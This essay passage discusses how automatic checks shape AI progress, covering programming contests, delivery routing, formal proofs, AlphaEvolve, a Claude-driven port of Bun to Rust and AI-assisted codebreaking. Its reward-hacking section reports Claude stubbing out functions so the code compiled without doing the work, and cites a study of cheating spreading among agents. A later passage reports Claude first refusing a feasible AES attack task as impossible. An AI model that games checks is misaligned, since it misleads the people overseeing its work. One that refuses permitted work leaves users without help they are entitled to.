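The ability seems to depend on vision, as MacGregor and Ormerod also thought. Most people would probably do much worse with a table of the 276 distances between 24 cities than with a map, while a program such as Concorde works from the distances anyway.

Writing a good heuristic is a better test of human ingenuity than drawing a route. AtCoder, which runs programming contests in Japan, invites twelve leading programmers to an annual final on optimisation problems too large to solve exactly. In 2025 OpenAI entered a model that worked on its own for ten hours. Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* reports that Przemysław Dębiak beat the model, which came second, by about 9.5%. An agent built by Sakana AI later won a regular AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 people. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization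 Programming Contest* puts the computing cost at $1,300.

The organisers of the July 2026 final chose a problem designed to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbers on a 20-by-20 stage to produce 100 given levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the parts. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports that a person briefly pulled ahead on the second day, but that OpenAI's system won with about seven times as many points as the best human.

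That ratio depends on the scoring formula, so it doesn't mean the AI's solution was seven times as good. The result is still a clear reversal after only a year. In the algorithm division, where answers are either right or wrong, OpenAI's system solved all five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) notes that two of them were not solved by any human.

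### What the drivers knew

AtCoder's organisers write the scoring formula before the contest starts, but a formula for a day of deliveries is harder to write. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest to match experienced drivers' routes rather than find the shortest ones. Contestants received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, and their programs had to propose the order of stops for about 3,000 others. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as capturing the drivers' tacit knowledge. Amazon had rated the routes for quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and all the test routes had high ratings.

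On the 1,107 routes Cook and his colleagues studied, the drivers' versions had 12.9% more travel time than the optimal ones, or about 23 minutes a day. *Just Passing Through*, by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops they can serve together. That knowledge could easily be worth 23 minutes. According to Merchán and colleagues, an average route involved 3.6 hours of travel between stops and 4.5 hours at them, so a slightly longer route with better parking might save time overall.

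The drivers can't be credited with the whole difference, though. Amazon's software gave them planned routes, which they adjusted along the way. Cook and colleagues point out that warehouse sorting and van loading can also restrict the order of stops. Contestants never saw the planned routes, so they couldn't tell which choices were the drivers' own.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 top prize with traditional optimisation, although the organisers had hoped that machine learning and other unconventional methods would outperform it. The winners looked for regularities in the drivers' routes, wrote them down as constraints, and had their program search for short routes, penalising those that broke the constraints. They scored 0.0248, where zero is a perfect match, and an MIT team came second with 0.0353. Members of that team later trained a neural network to predict the order in which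 drivers visit their stops. Mo, Wang and colleagues argue in *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) that an experienced driver's order may be better in practice than the shortest route.

UPS also found that the shortest route wasn't quite what it wanted. Its ORION system computes a route every day for each of its 55,000 American drivers, but keeps the routes fairly consistent from one day to the next. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) put the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million, and expected it to save $300–400 million a year. INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, quotes a driver who went from 110 stops a day to 115–118 in the same time. The quotation comes from a video UPS presented for an award, so it probably isn't typical, but a 5% gain is plausible.

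Programs can learn some of what drivers know by studying their routes, but they also copy choices that drivers make out of habit. Suppose a driver always leaves one street until the afternoon. Perhaps a school makes it impossible to park there in the morning, or the driver likes to have a late lunch nearby. The order of stops is the same either way, so a program that learns only from past routes can't distinguish between the two reasons. If the school closed, the driver would know to change the route, but the program would need new examples.

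The contest's scoring method has a similar weakness. It compares a proposed route with one a driver has already taken, so it can't check a plan for tomorrow or show that a proposed route is better than the driver's. To find out whether a new route is better, the company would have to send drivers out on it and measure their times, failed deliveries and accidents. It would also have to decide how many minutes of driving a safer route is worth, which it can't learn from the drivers' routes alone.

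## Software: programs checked by tests

A programmer can try out code in seconds, while a company has to send out a van to find out how well a delivery route works. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a function that sorts lists should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A computer can run thousands of such tests after every change without anyone reading the code. This fast, automatic checking is probably a large part of why AI systems improved so quickly at programming in 2025 and 2026.

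### The verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law, and lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
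3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the solution's actual quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets these conditions within a few years, but a lot depends on what counts as solvable. Suppose someone picks about half of a thousand 300-digit numbers, then publishes the full list and the sum of the numbers picked. A computer can check any proposed selection instantly and rank selections by how close they come to that sum, so the puzzle arguably meets all five conditions. But a selection whose sum is too high by one may share few numbers with the right selection, so the ranking doesn't help, and nobody knows a practical way to find the answer.

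Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But as he acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular. Most solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to check even if AI were just as good at tasks that are hard to check. The way AI systems are trained is a better reason to believe the law.

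### How a check trains a model

Suppose a language model writes sixteen programs for the same task, and two pass the tests. Reinforcement learning, the method that trained AlphaProof, then makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the choices it made in those two programs and slightly less likely to repeat the choices it made in the other fourteen. After many rounds, the model passes far more often. Nobody has to explain why programs failed or write a correct one for the model to copy.

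If all sixteen programs fail equally badly, the model learns nothing, because no attempt was better than the rest. A check that gives partial credit helps, which is why Wei includes ranking among his conditions. On the puzzle with a thousand crates, no attempt would ever be right, and the model would learn nothing useful from near misses.

The check only has to exist during training. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that need an answer key, such as competition maths. A model can train on thousands of old competition problems with published answers, then try new ones that have no key. People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei gives the example of a website of programming exercises, where someone has already written tests for each one.

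### A thousand tries

A checker is also useful after training, because it can pick out one good attempt from many bad ones. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 attempts, it is above 99%.

This works only if the checker is very accurate. Suppose one try in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 tries, we expect it to accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't change that percentage. To raise it to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers. On an easier task, where one try in ten is right, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers is much more useful, because 92% of the answers it accepts are right.

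Adding a second checker with the same error rate would raise the 9% to 91% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's. That condition is hard to meet, because two sets of tests by the same programmer, or two reviews by the same model, tend to miss the same things.

Without an automatic check, people have to sort good answers from bad, and they can't keep up. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 90.8% of those were real. But the firms probably received the most promising reports, so the others could be much less accurate.

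The model was less reliable at rating how serious the flaws were. It had rated eight of the 27 flaws with official catalogue numbers as critical, but only one kept that rating. One of the other seven required an attacker to already have privileged internal access, which is hard to tell from source code.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, combines a language model with repeated checking. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each of which produces a possible solution to the same problem. The language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the results. High-scoring programs become starting points for further changes. Like universal search, AlphaEvolve runs one program after another and checks their output, but it spends its time on variations of programs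 that already work fairly well.

Wei calls this "a very clever instantiation of guess-and-check". His example is fitting eleven hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible outer hexagon. The evaluator only has to check that no two hexagons overlap and measure the outer one. AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931. The winning program may be useless for any other problem, but as Wei points out, that doesn't matter when people want the answer to this one. As with delivery routes, the score doesn't prove that the arrangement is the best possible.

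The method also works without Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to set up the search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies expert instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. If the evaluator didn't check whether the hexagons overlap, the best solution would be to stack all eleven on top of each other. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding such hidden constraints and working out what to reward, and that many of these constraints became clear only after they saw early results.

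### A port in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun had been crashing and leaking memory, and Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

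The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once and finished it in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't an independent source. But in July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices.

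The agents relied on two automatic checks. The compiler first reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons between actual and expected results. The suite was written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. For most changes, one copy of Claude wrote the code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

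Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. After that he mostly watched for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Before accepting the result, he made sure the tests were really running.

The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. One came from a line that checked a value and also updated a list of files. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the build for users, so the update disappeared too. The build for developers kept the check and worked correctly.

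Translating a program into another language is close to the best case for automated programming. The old program shows what the new one should do on almost every input, and people had put years of work into the tests. A team writing a new product has no old version to compare it with, and much of its work is deciding what the product should do.

### Passing the test without doing the task

At one point Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the new program to compile. Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the functions' work. This satisfied the check but made no progress on the translation.

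Suppose the tests for a sorting function use only three lists. A program could store the three correct answers and return any other list unchanged. It would pass every test, so training would reward it as much as a program that can sort. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Trying more programs makes it more likely that one exploits a gap in the tests.

In November 2026, Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* measured how such behaviour spreads. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In projects like the Bun port, one agent's bad shortcut may therefore spread to the others. Sumner stopped the stubs within a few hours by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

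### Proofs instead of tests

Each test covers one input. A 64-megabyte file contains about half a billion bits, so there are about 2^500,000,000 such files. No computer could test a program on more than a tiny fraction of them, but a proof can cover them all.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Programmers had already written fuzz tests, which run the libraries on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact statements and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, from 239 starting points, the compiled programs finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes.

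The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted them. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with nearly 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found, then proved the corrected versions.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make such proofs common. Kleppmann would trust proved AI code over handwritten code, because a proof checker would reject any invalid proof. Progress since then has been fast. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* followed Claude and OpenAI models up to April 2026 on 20 small tasks. The models passed the tests 75 to 95 percentage points more often than they could prove the specification. They had to prove facts about a reference program, not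 their own, so these gaps don't show how many of their programs were wrong.

As in mathematics, a proof covers only what someone chose to state. For example, Claude could prove that an image decoder never crashes even if the decoder returned a blank picture for every file. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software". We also have to trust the definitions behind the proof. Claude's proofs assume a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time.

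Some parts of a program may have no complete specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and the user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what the engine should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even for software like the database, someone must write down how it should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers can't anticipate everything real users will do.

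### Rules that nobody wrote down

Wei says any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages. Professional testers have this problem too, but less severely. Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for one system, because each has to decide which facts are worth checking.

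Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic measured how much it helps a model to be told the rule that a program should follow. The experiment used 21 known bugs, each of which makes a program break such a rule without necessarily crashing it. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to find an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently. When it reviewed the code, it found 11 of the bugs without the rule and 20 with it. When it instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. Fuzzing with AI help found none without the rule and one with it.

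So for many of the bugs, the hard part was working out what the program should do. Newer models are better at this. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 without the rules, compared with one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Some of the gain may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs that were public by the end of 2024. But nine bugs were unknown to every model when the researchers asked about them directly. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and Sonnet 4.5 found none, which suggests a real improvement, though nine is a small sample.

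A model can often infer a rule from the rest of the code, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file should return the original, but it can't tell from the code alone whether customers wanted a compression program.

### Does training add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally, so it may not teach the model anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025). The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of tries.

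Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single try. With 256 tries per problem, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. If training raises the single-try chance to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the average single-try success rate rises from 1% to 30%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. On this view, training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and may make it less versatile.

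Two papers soon challenged this. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original had failed on every try. In June, Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that many of the original models' right answers came from faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even with many tries. A checker that checks only the final number is imperfect because hundreds of tries give a model many chances to be right by luck.

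Results from 2026 make the dispute less important in practice. Metz reports that OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week, and that such systems learn to write better proofs through reinforcement learning. Even if this training only sharpens existing abilities, that is evidently enough to solve some very hard problems.

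Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10^46, so no realistic number of tries would be enough. If training raises the rate to 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. The model could already do every step, but it could never have produced the proof. (Real systems can go back and correct mistakes, which helps them further.)

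### Which work comes first?

Much paid work has no automatic check. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People then judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. Judging takes much longer than running a test, and two judges may disagree. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

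The gap between these results fits the verifier's law. By July 2026 an OpenAI system had beaten the best human programmers at AtCoder, where a computer scores every entry, while even in the November result, professionals still did better on most freelance projects. But a sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that weak checks don't hold AI back for long. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, and parts of a freelance project are easy to check, such as whether a floor plan has the right dimensions. Companies can also train models with other models as judges, although a judge's mistakes can lead to reward hacking.

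The law is less successful at predicting which tasks AI learns first. Wei observes that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Yet chatbots were producing passable essays in 2022, years before they could write long formal proofs, which are among the easiest things to check. They learned to write essays by imitating human writing, which requires examples but no checker. A checker matters more when a model has to do better than its examples.

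The speed of the check also matters, as does where it takes place. In one of Wei's examples, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy takes years. An AI system could propose a thousand diets in a minute, but testing them would still require people to follow them for years.

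## Secret codes: security that depends on solving being hard

People usually want solutions to be easy to find as well as easy to check. Secret codes are an exception because they protect messages only while some problem stays hard to solve.

Multiplying 23 by 67 takes a few seconds on paper and gives 1,541. Finding the two numbers from 1,541 takes longer. We can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, until we reach the ninth, 23, which goes in exactly. RSA, a code that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on this difference. A typical user multiplies two secret primes of about 309 digits each and publishes the 617-digit product. Anyone can scramble a message with the product, but as far as anyone knows, unscrambling it requires the primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn, as we did with 1,541, could take more than 10^305 divisions.

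### Factoring without trying every prime

Not all current factoring methods use brute force, though MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) says they do. In the article's own example, researchers factored the product of two 97-digit primes in five months with 80 processors. They could have tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^94 primes of that length.

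Better methods use squares. The square of 45 is 2,025, which is 484 more than 1,541, and 484 is 22². So 1,541 = 45² − 22² = (45 − 22) × (45 + 22) = 23 × 67. If we start at 40, the smallest whole number whose square is above 1,541, we reach 45 on the sixth try.

With large numbers, such lucky differences are too rare, so programs look for several differences whose product is a square. The squares of 41, 43 and 54 exceed 1,541 by 140, 308 and 1,375. None of these is a square, but their product is 7,700². So (41 × 43 × 54)² and 7,700² differ by a multiple of 1,541, and a quick calculation of common divisors then gives the factors 23 and 67. The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers, is a more elaborate version of this. Its running time grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than any polynomial.

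Doubling the length of an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits (binary digits) makes multiplication about four times slower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, it also increases the number of steps needed for factoring from about 2^80 to 2^112, or four billion times as many. People who use codes can therefore stay ahead of faster computers by choosing longer keys.

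### Hard on almost every try

Factoring is in NP, since we can check a proposed factor with one division. If P = NP and someone had a practical algorithm for NP problems, RSA would be useless. But a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that RSA is safe, because factoring could be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard. Factoring is probably not NP-complete itself. A list of a number's prime factors lets us quickly check the answer to a question about its factors, whether that answer is "yes" or "no", and most researchers doubt that NP-complete problems have such short evidence for both answers.

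P ≠ NP is also only about the worst case. It could be true even if just one set of crates in a trillion were hard, which would be no use to someone who needs a new key every day. Codes need a way of generating problems that are almost always hard. Finding a factor of a random whole number, for example, is too often easy, because half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2.

The person who generates the problem also has to know its solution, or the intended reader couldn't decode anything. A one-way function lets someone generate a hard problem together with its solution. It is a calculation that is easy to carry out, but no fast program can undo it except for a tiny fraction of inputs. Multiplying two large random primes may be one, though nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

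In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on subset sum, the crate puzzle. The message determined which crates to pick, and the coded message was their total weight. To let the intended reader decode it, they started with an easy list, in which each crate weighs more than all the lighter ones together, and disguised the weights. In 1982 Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. Subset sum is NP-complete, but the code used only cases with a hidden pattern, and those were easy to solve.

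A hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, is supposed to be one-way as well. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the fingerprint of an unpublished paper's title, so he could later prove he had seen the paper. Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) reports that within an hour someone else posted a 16-word title with the same fingerprint. The title could have been found without undoing the function, because a title is much less random than a key. Someone who knows the subject, or has seen the paper, can suggest titles and check them.

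### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how hard NP problems are on average, so *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds we might be living in. It compares them using a story about the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss and his teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate Gauss with a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

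In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close enough to it is true. Gauss could "use the method of verifying the solution to automatically solve the problem", so Grouse could not stump him. Proofs and designs would be as easy to find as in Wigderson's picture, and a computer could learn a task by finding the simplest program that gives the same answers as a human expert. But eavesdroppers could break any code about as easily as people could design it, unless the code used a random key as long as the message, which both sides had in advance and used only once. Impagliazzo assumes that people know the fast algorithm, and he sets aside whether it would be fast enough to use.

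In Heuristica, hard NP problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. Automatic solving works nearly as well as in Algorithmica, except that delays can build up when each solution leads to the next problem. If each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, the time triples at every step. If the first problem takes a minute to think up, the tenth takes about two weeks and the twentieth more than 2,000 years. Codes don't work in Heuristica either, because an eavesdropper can spend more time on a message than its sender did.

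Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Many problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. People have to rely on heuristics, and they still can't use codes to keep secrets. One benefit is that a general program could learn to imitate an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

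One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, so Grouse can set a hard problem and then reveal the answer. There is no general way to solve problems automatically. People can sign messages, and two people who have already agreed on a short secret key can talk privately over a line that others can hear. But strangers can't agree on a secret key over that line.

In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil could talk aloud in class and settle on a problem that they can both solve but Gauss can't, even though he hears every word. Online shops rely on codes of this kind when they deal with new customers. Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania, but he saw no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard, and he called the existence of such codes "fragile at best".

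### Optiland

None of the five worlds has both automatic solving and secret codes. Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity (December 2020) that people were getting both anyway, in a world he calls Optiland. Phones could recognise faces and translate questions, weather forecasts had improved greatly, and Cook's team had found the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 pubs. People had expected such benefits from P = NP, yet the techniques behind them had done little to break codes.

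Optiland requires only that the problems people want to solve be easy, so it could still have secure codes. Heuristica can't have them, because its NP problems are easy on average however a program generates them, and RSA keys are one way of generating problems. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024) that theorists have no good mathematical description of the problems people want to solve, and that he doesn't even know the right questions to ask about them.

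On 4 November 2026, soon after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, he published "Another Step Towards Optiland" in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Computational Complexity* (2026). It begins with an old joke about winning the Clay prize for proving P = NP. In the usual version, the winner also collects the other six prizes, because a fast algorithm could find the proofs. Later that month Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those six problems, without such an algorithm.

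### Why codes might be different

Researchers who work on SAT solvers told Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard. RSA keys are an example, since the people who choose them want factoring to be hard. By contrast, a reader of Fortnow's blog pointed out in 2020 that nobody built England's pubs to make the shortest tour of them hard to find.

A nearly correct guess also doesn't help break a code. A delivery route 1% longer than the shortest is useful, and a program can improve it step by step. But 29 × 53 = 1,537 is only 4 less than 1,541, and knowing that doesn't help us find the factors of 1,541, which are 23 and 67. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that learning systems cope with complexity by working with probabilities. That works well for ordinary text, where some letters are much more likely than others. In a well-encrypted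 message every symbol looks equally likely, so even a model's best possible predictions of the symbols reveal nothing about the contents.

Another reader pointed out that practical problems are easy partly because people cooperate. Small formulas that defeat SAT solvers are simple to write, but engineers avoid writing their own problems that way, and solver builders have little reason to deal with them. Code makers, by contrast, try to create problems that code breakers can't solve.

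Part of the contrast may come from what people report. Researchers seldom publish a solver's failures, so useful problems seem easier than they are. Codes also seem stronger than they are, because people stop using the broken ones and lengthen the keys of the rest.

The argument about structure also fits some codes better than others. When two people share a secret key, their code can scramble the message as thoroughly as possible. In public-key codes such as RSA, the published key has to be mathematically related to the secret one, so an attacker always has some structure to look for.

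### Are the codes still unbroken?

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of products of two primes and challenged people to factor them. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, which has 829 bits. The computation was spread over tens of thousands of machines and would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits.

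Lu used the number field sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that his programs collected 8.3 billion different near misses, then worked out which to combine. AI agents helped write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost about $414,000. Lu says he used no new mathematical attack. Later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help and up to 2,048 graphics chips.

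Both numbers are still far short of 2,048 bits. John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key is about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary shared-key code, while the usual figure for RSA-2048 is 112 bits. By these figures, RSA-2048 is 2^38, or about 275 billion, times harder to break. At Lu's prices, factoring one RSA-2048 key would cost around 10^17 dollars, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output.

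A much faster method would change that. On 24 November Aaronson wrote that he had repeatedly heard rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic could factor in polynomial time. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes a more definite statement from 27 November, in which he said he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result in codebreaking. He added that the result wouldn't immediately endanger systems in use. This is second-hand evidence about unpublished work, and no lab has announced a fast factoring algorithm.

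Three days later, Anthropic published a result on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New American standards for codes use lattices because a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, would make factoring easy. 路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, explains that Anthropic's method would also need a far larger quantum computer than any that exists, and would even then be far too slow to be practical.

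On 2 December the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some codes now in use. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning was not about the lattice result. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the agency and two other government offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the two companies are withholding their methods. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the flaws don't affect RSA, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

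In June, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity (2026) that codes "remain unbreakable", which now seems too strong. The official advice is to move to the new standards, although Anthropic says its lattice result lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the main ones use. Still, nobody has publicly broken a widely used code at its recommended key length, so Optiland still fairly describes what people can do in practice.

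AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* suggests that AI has a real chance of proving that every public-key code can be broken, which would leave us in Minicrypt at best. Such a proof would require a method that works against codes nobody has invented yet, and Impagliazzo couldn't see how anyone would start. Breaking every known public-key code would be easier, and nearly as bad for the people who use them.

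### Who found the hidden structure?

People can still find such weaknesses without AI. In autumn 2026, researchers in San Diego and France showed how to forge certain RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attacker needs temporary access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives, which most common uses of RSA don't allow. With enough of the device's outputs, forging signatures for a 1,024-bit key took the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core, while factoring the key would take at least 500,000 years. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the team wrote all its code by hand. Team member Nadia Heninger said AI tools would almost certainly make the attack more efficient.

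In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with researchers from the same institutions, improved on the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys, a length that is already obsolete. The Russian technology site iXBT reports a 1,600-fold improvement, although processor time in the test fell by a factor of only 3.5.

Claude Mythos Preview itself came up with the main idea for an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would be safe from quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its security relies on the difficulty of working out how two descriptions of the same lattice match up. Earlier researchers had proved that an unusual symmetry of the lattice would help an attacker who could find one efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found one, and that the work took about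 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. It still takes exponential time, and larger keys remain impractical to break, but keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought. The need for longer keys removed much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

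The person running the project knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. One copy of Claude had rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. In a separate project, Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES, a widely used shared-key code, because it considered the task impossible, but a researcher kept telling it to look for something new. Within a week it had sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by 200 to 800 times, though the attack is still far too slow to use.

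The researchers could easily check the HAWK attack by running it on a key and seeing whether it worked. The AES attack can't be run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right, about four times as long as Claude took to find it.

Finding what experts had missed still took ingenuity in both cases, but most of it came from Claude. People chose the targets, and earlier mathematicians had shown why a symmetry in HAWK's lattice was worth looking for. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people are still choosing new ones. If those codes withstand attacks by AI, we will have better reason to trust them than we had to trust HAWK, which only people had tested.

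## General relativity: a discovery with no checker written in advance

Someone who guesses the right key to a code usually knows at once, because the message becomes readable, but a physicist with a new theory of gravity can't tell so easily whether it is right. Wigderson's thesis that scientists can efficiently recognise a solution once they have one is therefore harder to defend for theories than for codes or proofs. The best argument for the thesis treats a theory as a short program.

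### Theories as short programs

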